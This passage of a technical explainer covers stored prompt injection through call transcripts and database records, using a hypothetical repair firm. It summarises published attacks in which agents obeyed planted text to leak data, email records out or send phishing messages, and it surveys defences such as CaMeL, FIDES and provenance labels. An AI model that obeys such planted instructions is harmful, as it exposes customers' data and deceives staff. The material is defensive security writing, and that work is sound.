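CREATE POLICY own_calls ON calls FOR SELECT
  USING (account_number = current_user);
```

Here `current_user` is the name of the database account that sent the query, so each customer would need an account named after their number. The condition applies however the model phrases the query, and the database adds it even if the programmer forgets to. Superusers are exempt, and so is the table's owner unless the firm changes a setting, so the assistant must not connect as either.

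Separate accounts are inconvenient, and many applications use one account for everybody. Wang and colleagues point out that the database then can't identify which user a query is for. Developers often work around this by storing the customer's number in a session setting, which the rule reads instead of `current_user`. That works for fixed queries, but in PostgreSQL an ordinary `SELECT` can call a function that changes the setting. A model that writes its own SQL could therefore switch to another customer's number, and a checker that allows every `SELECT` wouldn't stop it. If the firm can't give customers separate accounts, it should offer them only fixed queries.

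The rule above is also flawed because it relies on `account_number`, which a model extracted from what the caller said. No database setting can fix this. A caller who gives a neighbour's number would put their own transcript, including any planted instructions, among the rows that the neighbour's assistant reads. The firm should add a column that its own code fills in only after confirming who called, and base the rule on that column.

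Even with the right column and a read-only role, the assistant has to read transcripts to answer questions about them. Text planted by a caller can't make the assistant delete a row, but it can change what the assistant reports to the manager.

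## What happens when stored text is read later

A planted sentence can do little during the dishwasher call itself, because the phone agent can only look up an account and quote the price of a pump. But the `calls` table stores the sentence. In stored prompt injection, the text can take effect when a model later reads the record, which may happen that night or a year later. If the repair firm buys an AI search tool next spring, that tool will read last autumn's calls.

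The vendor's payload labels each turn as the caller's or the agent's, but that label is lost when a claim moves from the transcript to `refund_request`. By the time the claim appears in a dashboard or monthly spreadsheet, it looks like any other company record. Its new readers can also do more than the caller could. The nightly agent sees every customer's calls and drafts payments, and staff use systems that no caller can reach.

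### AI agents

Salesforce, which makes software for customer records, has dealt with this problem repeatedly. Its Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's website and saves what visitors type as "leads", or possible customers. Employees can then ask Agentforce, Salesforce's system of AI agents, about those leads. In July 2025, the security company Noma reported an attack, which it named ForcedLeak, on this setup.

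*Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) describes how Noma prepared the attack. Noma first asked Agentforce general-knowledge questions, and the answers suggested that the agent was not limited to Salesforce business. Noma then chose to plant text in the Web-to-Lead form's Description field because that field accepts long entries. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* reports that the text mixed harmless requests with one to collect email addresses from the customer records.

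The planted instructions took effect only when an employee asked an ordinary question about the lead. The agent, which could also query other leads, followed them along with the employee's request. It ended its answer with an image whose web address contained the stolen email addresses. When the employee's side of the system requested the image, it sent the email addresses to Noma's server.

Salesforce allowed images only from a list of approved sites, but one domain on the list had expired and anyone could buy it. The Hacker News (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce recovered the domain, and on September 8 it introduced Trusted URLs, a control that stops agents from sending output to unapproved addresses.

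Neither change stopped the agent from obeying text in the form. In April 2026, Capsule Security announced PipeLeak, an attack in which text in a lead form again took over an Agentforce agent, according to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026). CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reported that this time the agent emailed customer records out in bulk. Salesforce responded by requiring a person to confirm an agent's email-based actions by default, according to Claw Times, a small news site that cites VentureBeat.

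Another attack, SalesBleed, got past Trusted URLs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* describes how a planted lead makes an agent look up company names and deal sizes, then leak them through DNS, the system that finds the network address for a site's name. The attacker needed no Salesforce account, and no employee had to click anything. The security company Zenity reported the flaw in June 2026, and Salesforce finished the fix on August 18.

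Each repair blocked one route for data to leave, but the form still passed strangers' text to an agent with broad access. Microsoft had a similar problem with ShareLeak, which used SharePoint forms to attack agents built with its Copilot Studio. Microsoft patched it in January 2026, but Claw Times reports that data could still get out afterwards. Researchers found all of these flaws, and none of the accounts describes a theft by criminals.

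#### A support ticket that leaked credentials

An attacker can get data out through a table that the agent can write to and the attacker can read, without using an image or an email. The security company General Analysis demonstrated this in 2025 with Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases. Willison (2025) summarises the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer connects Cursor, an AI coding assistant, to a database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give models access to outside tools. An attacker then files a support ticket containing instructions for the assistant.

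Later, when the developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets, Cursor reads the planted text, opens a private table of integration tokens (credentials for other services) and adds the contents to the ticket as a new message. The attacker only has to open the ticket to read them. As in Pedro and colleagues' experiments with job postings, a routine question from an honest user triggers the attack.

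The assistant used the database role `service_role`, which row-level security doesn't restrict. In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase objected that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security, but accepted that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. Supabase added that no customer had reported a leak of this kind.

Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode. Willison points out that this mode removes the attacker's way of getting the data, because the agent can't write the tokens into the ticket. Supabase still ranks prompt injection as the main concern in read-only mode, since an agent can also reveal private data in its answers. The company had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using other models to spot dangerous text. Both measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

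Its strongest advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data, meaning the live records of real customers. The repair firm can follow this for its developers' coding assistants, which work just as well on made-up calls, but not for the nightly agent, which has to read real ones.

#### Planted text that turns on the staff

Attacks can also target the firm's employees, as Park showed in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* for the security company Trend Micro. Park's team built a test agent, Pandora, that answers questions about a sample database by writing SQL and summarising the results.

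In Park's scenario, the attacker writes instructions in a customer field such as feedback or delivery notes. When a customer-service worker asks for that customer's purchases, the query results include the planted text, and the model writes an email instead of summarizing them. The email imitates a security notice from the IT department and contains a link that displays a legitimate-looking address but leads to a malicious site. The agent's email function then sends the message to colleagues, who have more reason to trust it than a message from a stranger.

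Park gives no success rates, and Trend Micro designed Pandora for these tests, so the tests show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work on a commercial product. Park recommends cleaning input, detecting malicious intent and strictly controlling access. Access control is the most dependable of the three here, because an agent with no email function can't send the message even if the text misleads it.

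Taking the email function away from one agent may not prevent a data leak if that agent can ask another to send the message. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found this problem in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to handle support tickets. He put a line in a ticket asking any AI agent that read it to email him data from someone else's ticket. The agent that read it used other agents that could read customer records and send email. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working "as designed". The company updated its documentation and warned customers, but left the feature on by default. Costello argues that customers should have to turn it on themselves.

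The repair firm can protect itself by limiting what the nightly agent can read and where its output can go. Even without redesigning the agent, the firm can give it a database role that reads only the day's calls, and deny it access to email, the web and other agents. The firm also needs to restrict where the agent's drafts are sent. If its software automatically emails the agent's explanation of a refund to the caller, an attacker could use that explanation to collect whatever the agent can read.

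### Has anyone attacked through a call transcript?

All of these cases began with typed text. There appears to be no public report of a real attack in which a call or meeting transcript was later used to take over an agent. This is weak evidence of safety, because a company might never trace a strange refund back to a sentence in an old call, and would have little reason to publish the finding if it did.

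The Hacker News (2026) reported a January 2026 case in which Miggo Security hid a dormant instruction in the description of a calendar invitation. Google's Gemini assistant later followed the instruction and wrote details of private meetings into a new calendar event. The instruction was typed, so the attack did not involve speech recognition. Google has fixed the flaw.

People can also influence the record of a meeting without hijacking the model. Schneier on Security's *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* (2025) discusses speakers who phrase their remarks so that an AI note-taker will give them more weight. It cites research showing that models often overweight statements at the start or end of a transcript and neglect the middle. A caller to the repair firm could exploit this by claiming in their last sentence that a refund was approved, which a keyword filter would not flag.

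In laboratory tests, agents have acted on instructions in transcripts. *You Are the Trigger* tested agents on transcripts into which a backdoored speech recogniser had inserted an instruction. With one such recogniser, the share of altered transcripts that led to a harmful transfer was about 95% for GPT-4o, 76% for Claude Opus, 71% for Claude Sonnet and 49% for Claude Haiku. A caller who speaks an instruction has less control over its wording in the transcript than a backdoored recogniser does, and a real payment system should have more checks than the simulated bank used in the tests.

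Tools for testing voice agents mostly examine the conversation. Zhang's *For Prompt Injection, Press 1*, a 2026 presentation at the hacker conference DEF CON, describes an open-source program that phones AI agents, speaks attack scenarios and analyses the replies. An agent could pass every such test and still store a sentence that manipulates an AI agent that reads it later. The repair firm can test for this by phoning a test copy of its system and asking whatever software reads the call to add a harmless code word to its notes. If the word appears in the nightly agent's drafts, text from a call can reach that agent's output.

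### Search indexes and memory

The nightly agent reads each new row once, but if the firm also builds a search index of old calls, a single row can affect many answers. For example, staff might ask how the firm usually handles leaking dishwashers, and the software would find similar calls and give them to a model as background, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

Ordinary search looks for matching words. These indexes look for similar meanings, using a model that turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts about similar things get similar lists. A common way to compare two lists, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

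```
similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
```

The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists when drawn as arrows. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24 / 25, or 0.96. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1. Real embeddings often contain more than a thousand numbers, but the calculation is the same.

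An attacker who can guess what staff will ask can write a record that ranks high in the search results. Park describes an agent that caches earlier results by title. The attacker submits a record with a likely title and puts instructions in its content. The agent doesn't find the title in the cache, so it computes an embedding and saves the record. When a user later searches for something similar, the agent retrieves the planted record and passes its title and content to the model that writes the summary. The same record can trigger the attack again for anyone who asks a similar question.

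Deleting the row from `calls` doesn't solve the problem if the index still holds a copy. Each index entry should carry the ID of its source row so that the firm can remove both together. The search program should also check who is asking before it returns a record, because a shared index can otherwise expose one customer's words to another customer's assistant. For repair advice, the firm could index only its technicians' notes and leave out callers' words.

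Memory creates a similar risk. If the phone agent remembers topics from earlier calls, as in ElevenLabs' example, an attacker could call with a customer's number as a fake caller ID and leave text for the agent to read during that customer's next call. The customer would not know why the agent was behaving strangely.

Companies already try to influence the memories of AI assistants for commercial gain. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, aimed at biasing assistants' recommendations, though the count doesn't show how many recommendations changed. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance chief asks an assistant to compare cloud suppliers, and it strongly recommends the company that planted the prompt. Microsoft also found that several previously reported attacks no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot.

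The repair firm's phone agent doesn't need free text from earlier calls. A program could save one topic from a fixed list, such as "billing" or "dishwasher repair", and delete it after a few months. If the firm wants the agent to remember more, the agent should load those details only after the caller passes an identity check, and staff should be able to see and erase them.

### Browsers

Web pages are written in HTML, which uses tags in angle brackets for formatting, images and scripts. If the firm's dashboard inserts a stored summary into a page as HTML, the browser treats any tags in the summary as part of the page. This flaw is called stored cross-site scripting, or stored XSS, and an attacker can use it to run a script in the browser of whoever opens the row. The script acts with that person's permissions, so on the refunds page it might press the approve button.

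A caller can hardly dictate a working script or SQL injection, but typed caller names, web chats and tool results can carry either intact. Park notes that attackers can put XSS payloads as well as prompts into the text a search index stores.

In 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews found a flaw of this kind in Lena, Lenovo's support chatbot. A message to the chatbot made it reply in HTML, and the conversation history stored the reply. When the user asked for a human, the support worker's browser loaded the conversation and sent out the cookie that kept the worker logged in. An attacker could have used the cookie to enter the support system as that worker. Lenovo has since fixed the flaw.

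*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that combined prompt injection with two older kinds of web flaw. One was an HTML injection that relied on a race condition, where the outcome depends on the order of two events. A single click on a link could expose emails, login codes and private files. The attack began with that link rather than a stored record, but it also relied on a browser treating a model's output as HTML.

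The cure is **output encoding**, which means rewriting special characters, at the moment of display, so that the browser shows them instead of acting on them. The character `<` becomes `&lt;`, and the reader still sees an angle bracket. In JavaScript, the difference can be a single property:

```
cell.innerHTML   = row.summary   // unsafe: the browser acts on tags
cell.textContent = row.summary   // safe: the browser shows tags as text
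```

Many web frameworks encode text by default, so the risk is in the places where a developer has turned encoding off. A common reason is to show formatting on the dashboard, since models often write in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and bold type. After the Markdown is converted to HTML, a sanitiser should remove all but a short list of harmless tags. The firm can also add a content security policy, which tells the browser where scripts and images may come from, in case a developer forgets to encode a field.

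OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications includes improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to any other component without enough validation or cleaning. OWASP advises developers to treat the model like any other user and to encode its output before displaying it.

### Spreadsheets

Someone at the firm may later export the `calls` table to a CSV file, a plain-text format with commas between the columns, and open it in a spreadsheet. Most spreadsheet programs treat a cell that begins with `=` as a formula, and some do the same with `+`, `-` or `@`. A formula can read other cells, and some functions can put those values into a link or fetch a web address. Current programs usually warn before they contact an outside site, but a worker who trusts the firm's own export may click through the warning.

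Formula injection is unlikely in the transcript column, because a transcript normally opens with the agent's greeting. Short fields are more exposed. An attacker could type a formula into the caller name field, or try to get the extraction model to start `refund_request` with an equals sign.

The most reliable fix is to export a proper spreadsheet file and mark each column from `calls` as text. If the firm has to use CSV, the export program can put an apostrophe before any value that begins with a risky character. Putting quotation marks around the value doesn't help, because the spreadsheet removes them and then reads the formula. The program can't just reject values that begin with a risky character, because international phone numbers begin with a plus sign.

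### Links and images in messages

The firm might also post each summary to a staff chat channel or send it by email. Many mail and chat programs load images automatically, and each request sends the image's full address to the server that hosts it. If an agent has put private data into that address, that server receives the data as soon as somebody opens the message. A link normally sends data only when somebody clicks it, but many chat programs fetch the linked page immediately to show a preview.

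ForcedLeak and EchoLeak both used an image to carry data out, a technique called image exfiltration. In EchoLeak, which Aim Labs published in June 2025, a crafted email led Microsoft 365 Copilot to put sensitive data into an image address, according to Zenity. The attack got past Copilot's content security policy by going through a Microsoft domain that the policy trusted. In ForcedLeak, which Willison calls a classic example of image exfiltration (*ForcedLeak*), the trusted domain had expired.

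A list of approved domains is therefore safe only if everything those domains do is safe. The firm should list exact addresses where it can, and remove a domain from the list before letting it expire. SalesBleed also shows that data can escape even if the browser never loads the page, because looking up a site's name sends that name, and any data hidden in it, to a server the attacker may control.

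Blocking remote images and link previews stops most automatic leaks. For summaries, the firm can also have a program remove every web address before it sends the message as plain text. The program can then add one link of its own, built from the row's ID, that opens the call in the dashboard. Staff lose nothing they need, and the link can't lead to a malicious site like the one in Park's scenario.

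### Why cleaning text on arrival isn't enough

Each program that reads a stored transcript treats different characters as special, so cleaning the text once in the webhook handler, though simpler, won't make it safe for all of them. The table below shows what four of these programs should receive if a caller named Dan & Joe's rings from +15550142.

| Reader | Name | Phone number |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | `Dan &amp; Joe&#39;s` | `+15550142` |
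| Value inside a web address | `Dan%20%26%20Joe%27s` | `%2B15550142` |
| CSV file for a spreadsheet | `Dan & Joe's` | `'+15550142` |
| Plain-text message | `Dan & Joe's` | `+15550142` |

The firm should store the original text and let each program encode it for its own output, because no single encoded version suits all four. If the handler saved the web-page version, a text message would greet the caller as "Dan &amp;amp; Joe&amp;#39;s", and staff who searched for the name might not find it. A dashboard that encodes its output would encode the text again and show the codes on screen. If the handler deleted every special character instead, it would damage names, phone numbers and the evidence of what the caller said.

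No equivalent encoding exists for a language model. Any version of the text that the model can interpret may also contain an instruction it will follow, and detectors catch only some of those instructions. Noma advised Salesforce's customers to validate input and look for injections in every field that outsiders can fill in, which is worth doing as one layer of defense. The repair firm's handler can safely limit the length of each field and refuse a phone number that contains letters.

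Noma also told those customers to audit the leads they already had, since a new filter doesn't apply to rows already stored. Similarly, before the repair firm puts a new agent, index or dashboard connected to `calls` into use, it has to consider what that program will do with every old transcript in the table.

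## How to keep untrusted text from triggering actions

Since neither encoding nor detectors can reliably neutralise planted instructions, the repair firm should assume that a caller will eventually fool the nightly agent, and limit what the agent can do when that happens. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A caller can request a refund but can't approve one, so an agent that has read a caller's words should only be able to request one.

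### Recording where each value came from

To apply this rule, the firm's software needs a record of whose text the agent has read. This provenance record shows where each value came from and who could have influenced it.

Once a webhook passes the signature check, the handler adds the first labels, using a fixed list that a programmer wrote to label each field. In the dishwasher call, the caller's turns get the label `caller`, and the pump's price gets `supplier` because it came from the supplier's catalogue. Strictly, every label should also include the vendor, because it could alter anything it sends, but the examples here leave it out.

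A value made from other values takes the labels of all of them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a label as the set of people who could have written a value, and combine labels with a union:

```
writers(result) = writers(input 1) ∪ writers(input 2) ∪ ...
```

The vendor's model reads the whole transcript before it writes the summary and fills in the fields, so the summary, the account number and the refund request all get the labels `{caller, supplier}`. They keep both labels even if they don't mention the pump, because text in the catalogue could have made the model leave something out.

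The handler then stores the labels with the row, which gives the `calls` table five new columns.

| New column | Value for the dishwasher call | What fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| `conversation_id` | `conv_4821` | Webhook handler, from the signed message |
| `origin_check` | `valid_signature` | Webhook handler |
| `sources` | `{"transcript": ["caller", "supplier"], "refund_request": ["caller", "supplier"]}`, and so on for each value | Webhook handler, from the fixed list |
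| `verified_account` | `20417733` | Identity check |
| `identity_method` | `link_to_phone_on_file` | Identity check |

The old `account_number` column holds whatever number a model found in the conversation, while `verified_account` holds the account the caller has shown they control. To fill in `verified_account`, the firm texts a link to the phone number on file, and the customer confirms the call on the firm's own website. If the customer read a code aloud to the phone agent instead, a dishonest vendor could use the code.

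Finally, other programs check the labels before they act. The dashboard can show any value, but the refund program takes the account only from `verified_account` and ignores any statement about approval that a caller could have influenced. Rows from before the change have no labels, so programs should treat a missing label as untrusted. The agent's database role can't write to the new columns, so a manipulated agent can't relabel a row.

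All of this depends on the first label being right. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that labeling is where real deployments will fail, and that none of the systems they surveyed adequately explains how to assign labels. At the repair firm, an employee might copy a caller's sentence into an internal note. If the software labels the note `staff`, the planted text becomes trusted.

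### One model reads, another acts

An agent must be able to use callers' words to be useful to the firm. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model can use tools but reads only trusted requests, while the quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes work between them.

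Suppose the manager asks an assistant to text her a summary of the latest call:

1. The privileged model reads her request and asks for the latest call.
2. The controller fetches the transcript, saves it as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller sends the transcript to the quarantined model and saves the summary as `$VAR2`.
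5. The privileged model asks the controller to text `$VAR2` to the manager, and the controller inserts the words as it sends the message.

The quarantined model can return any text, because the privileged model never sees it. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

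Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes software harder to build and less pleasant to use, and its protection fails if a single mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model.

The pattern also has a gap, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in 2025. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, using the email address in some meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model then sends the document without reading the address. At the repair firm, a planted sentence could put a neighbour's account number into a variable in the same way.

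### Six restricted designs

Willison's proposal is one of six designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and elsewhere. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with today's kind of language model. They suggest building agents for specific jobs, so that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text can't trigger any harmful action.

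| Design | What the model that reads untrusted text may return | What enforces this | What an attacker can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | One action from a fixed list | A program rejects other actions and never shows the model their results | Which listed action runs |
| Plan, then execute | Content for steps the agent has already planned | A program runs only those steps | The content, such as the body of an email |
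| Map-reduce | A short answer about one document | A separate model call for each document, and a check on the answer's format | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual model | Any text, stored under a variable name | The controller hides the text from the model that has tools | The value of the variable |
| Code, then execute | Values for a program the agent has already written | An interpreter runs only that program | The values |
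| Context minimisation | A request in a fixed form, such as a database query | A program deletes the original words before a model writes the reply | The request |

Map-reduce suits the nightly agent because it processes each new row in a separate prompt, so a caller can affect only the answer about their own call. If the agent reads all the new rows in one prompt, a sentence in one call can affect another customer's refund.

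Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a design for the manager's dashboard assistant in which the model writes the query and the analysis code before it sees any data. Since no model reads the results, a planted transcript can't change the answer by giving a model instructions. The assistant also can't see when its first query fails to answer the question and try another.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss ten applications but report no experiments. Tests of CaMeL and FIDES, two systems built on these ideas, give a better idea of the restrictions' benefits and drawbacks.

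### CaMeL

CaMeL is Debenedetti and colleagues' own answer to the problem with Bob's address. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and records which values each variable came from. For a refund, the privileged model might write this:

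```
call   = get_call("conv_4821")
number = ask_quarantined_model("Which account does the caller give?",
                               call.transcript)
pay_refund(account=number, amount=80)
```

The quarantined model can return only a value for `number`, which the interpreter tags with its source, the transcript. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL and uses the same arrangement, describes CaMeL's policies as Python functions that the interpreter runs when the program calls a tool. The repair firm's policy for `pay_refund` would require an account that came from the identity check. The interpreter would therefore stop this program at its last line, whether or not anyone had fooled the quarantined model.

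Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's everyday tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Among attacks of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop, none succeeded.

A later test found that CaMeL's policies made many more tasks fail. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with two newer models. With its policies off, CaMeL completed 67% and 71% of the tasks without attacks, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. With its policies on, it completed 37.5% with either model, and no attack succeeded in the 588 attacked runs that finished. Most of the protection therefore came from planning before reading, while the policies stopped the last few attacks and made CaMeL fail about half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The percentages are uncertain because there were only 16 tasks, and banking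 is an unusually hard case because many of its tasks tell the agent to act on what a document contains.

Garby and colleagues also found mistakes in how CaMeL tracks information. In this simplified example, an attacker wants to know whether a customer's balance is above $1,000:

```
rich = True
if balance <= 1000:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("attacker", "rich")
```

If the balance is $5,000, the program skips `rich = False`. CaMeL marks a variable as private only when the program changes it, so `rich` stays public even though it reveals something about the balance, and the email goes out. The repair firm is unlikely to face this exact attack, but the example shows how hard it is to write a tracker without gaps.

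To avoid such mistakes, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language and used a proof checker to prove that its tracking is sound. Randori, their agent in this language, can endorse a value, meaning deliberately accept untrusted data for a particular purpose. It completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model. The attack succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file.

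The same kind of attack had succeeded against CaMeL, whose designers consider it outside the system's scope. This attack matters a great deal to the repair firm because a refund request is a caller's description of a payment they want. Tracking can confirm that the request came from the caller, but the firm can tell whether it owes the money only from the billing record.

#### When one agent instructs another

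Labels can also disappear between agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no extra policies. One agent read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and the third coordinated them. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

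The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as untrusted data. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the entire request as trusted instructions and emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their fix sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix. Given the 0.2% rate, the benchmark's standard attacks seem to exploit this gap rarely, although an attacker who knows about it could exploit it.

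The `calls` table creates the same kind of boundary. If the nightly agent writes a note that another agent later reads as an instruction, the second agent is trusting the caller's words, so the note needs a `sources` label too.

### Information-flow control and FIDES

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, an older security technique that labels data and restricts where it can go. Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) uses the same technique in an agent that chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one.

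FIDES keeps a single label for everything the main model has read so far. After the model reads one untrusted sentence, the whole conversation counts as untrusted, and the agent can no longer use tools that require trusted input. To avoid this, FIDES replaces untrusted values with variable names before the main model sees them. If the agent needs information about a hidden value, it can query a quarantined model, which software restricts to answers of a set type, such as yes or no. A policy can let the main model act on a yes-or-no answer because an attacker controls only one bit.

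Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the successful attacks, after they removed cases the benchmark misjudged, and the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75 | 70 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 37 | 73 | 37.5 | 20 |
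| Hidden variables, no quarantined model or policies | 0 | 47.5 | 43 | 57.4 | 38.1 |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 63.5 | 50 | 65 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59 | 41 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES stopped every attack but completed far fewer tasks than the ordinary agent, partly because GPT-4o had trouble with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's score on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

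The perfect security score warrants some caution. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the test couldn't measure what happens when a developer forgets a label. They also didn't test the restricted answer types because few tasks needed them.

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. A tool that a developer forgets to label is trusted by default, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). The repair firm should instead treat unlabeled tools as untrusted by default.

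Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes further prototypes, including one for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot CLI. GitHub's server labels files from private repositories as both private and trusted. That may be reasonable for code that only employees can write, but it would be a mistake for the `calls` table, which is private yet contains strangers' words.

### How much do the test results prove?

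Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks. Published detectors also looked strong on such sets until Nasr and colleagues used attacks designed to beat them. Narisetty and colleagues, of the security company LaunchSafe, warn that nobody has tested these newer defences as thoroughly as the detectors.

Progent makes a start on this problem by checking each tool call against a set of rules. On part of AgentDojo, with a small open model, it cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. A handwritten attack designed to mislead the model that updates Progent's rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but it was the only such attack tested, and its milder wording may have made it less persuasive to the agent.

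*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences on newly generated attacks. Without a defence, 17.5% of the attacks succeeded. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove planted text, let through 7.5% of the attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have had as few as 40 cases. Still, a firm could reasonably choose PromptArmor for an agent whose mistakes are easy to fix, and a stricter design for one that moves money.

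None of these designs ensures that a summary is accurate. A quarantined model can still write that a furious caller was satisfied, and the software will label the sentence correctly and show it to staff.

### Limiting combinations of powers

A simpler approach is to deny an agent certain combinations of powers. In June 2025, Willison called the combination of access to private data, access to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, look up a secret and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

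The nightly agent has to read untrusted content, so the firm should remove one of the other two powers, and preferably both.

The trifecta describes data theft, but a wrongful refund requires only untrusted content and the ability to make payments. The firm must therefore also keep the agent away from payments, even if the agent can't read anything private.

Labels allow a more flexible limit, because software can block a combination only when it actually occurs. Microsoft gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the sales figures. Marco has written too, and isn't allowed to see them yet. A reply based on both emails may go only to people who could read both:

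```
{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}
```

The agent can't send that reply to Marco without asking. This example has no attacker, so it shows that the check also catches honest mistakes. At the repair firm, it would stop an agent from including details from one customer's call in a reply to another.

Splitting powers between agents doesn't help if one agent reads another's notes, so the firm has to consider everything an agent reads, including rows that other agents wrote.

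### Do people notice bad requests?

Many of these systems ask a person for approval when a policy blocks an action. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and later evidence suggests he was right to worry.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the software to approve actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. Some cases involved both problems. The reports can't show how often people prevent damage, because they cover only cases where damage occurred.

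People also seem rarely to notice when an attacker uses a compromised agent to deceive them, according to research by Li and colleagues cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). The paper adds that the request may not contain the information a person needs. An employee who sees "Refund $80 for duplicate charge" can't judge it without the billing record.

In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that time and fatigue affect how closely people watch an agent, and that people care whether they can undo an action. Comparable studies of staff who approve refunds are hard to find.

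Staff at the repair firm should see few requests, and each should show the payments from the billing system above anything a model wrote. Approval should apply to one exact account and amount, so that a later change to either cancels it. Holding the money for a day would give staff time to reverse a mistake. The firm can also measure how careful its reviewers are by occasionally adding a test refund that they should reject.

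### Rebuilding the repair firm's pipeline

In the new design, the nightly agent only proposes a reason for a refund. For each call, a model without tools reads the transcript and returns `double_charge`, `faulty_repair`, `missed_visit` or `none`. A program rejects any other answer and passes the reason to a fixed function:

```
def decide(call, reason):
    if reason == "none":
        return "no refund"
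    if call.origin_check != "valid_signature":
        return "ask staff"
    if call.verified_account is None or reason != "double_charge":
        return "ask staff"
    charge = billing.find_duplicate(call.verified_account)
    if charge is None:
        return "refuse"
    if charge.amount > 100 or billing.recent_refund(call.verified_account):
        return "ask staff"
    return billing.refund_to_original_card(charge)
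```

Here `find_duplicate` looks for a second, unrefunded payment for the same repair. A planted sentence that makes the model answer `double_charge` only triggers this search. If the search finds a duplicate, the customer gets back money the firm owed them.

The table compares three attacks on the old pipeline with the same attacks on the new one. In the old pipeline, the handler checked no signatures and the agent drafted refunds from the extracted fields.

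| Attack | Old design | What stops it in the new design | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider forges a webhook that requests a refund to a chosen account | The agent drafts the refund, and an invented transcript supports it | The handler rejects the message because it has no valid signature | With a stolen signing secret, the outsider can add rows, but those that request refunds go to staff because they have no verified account |
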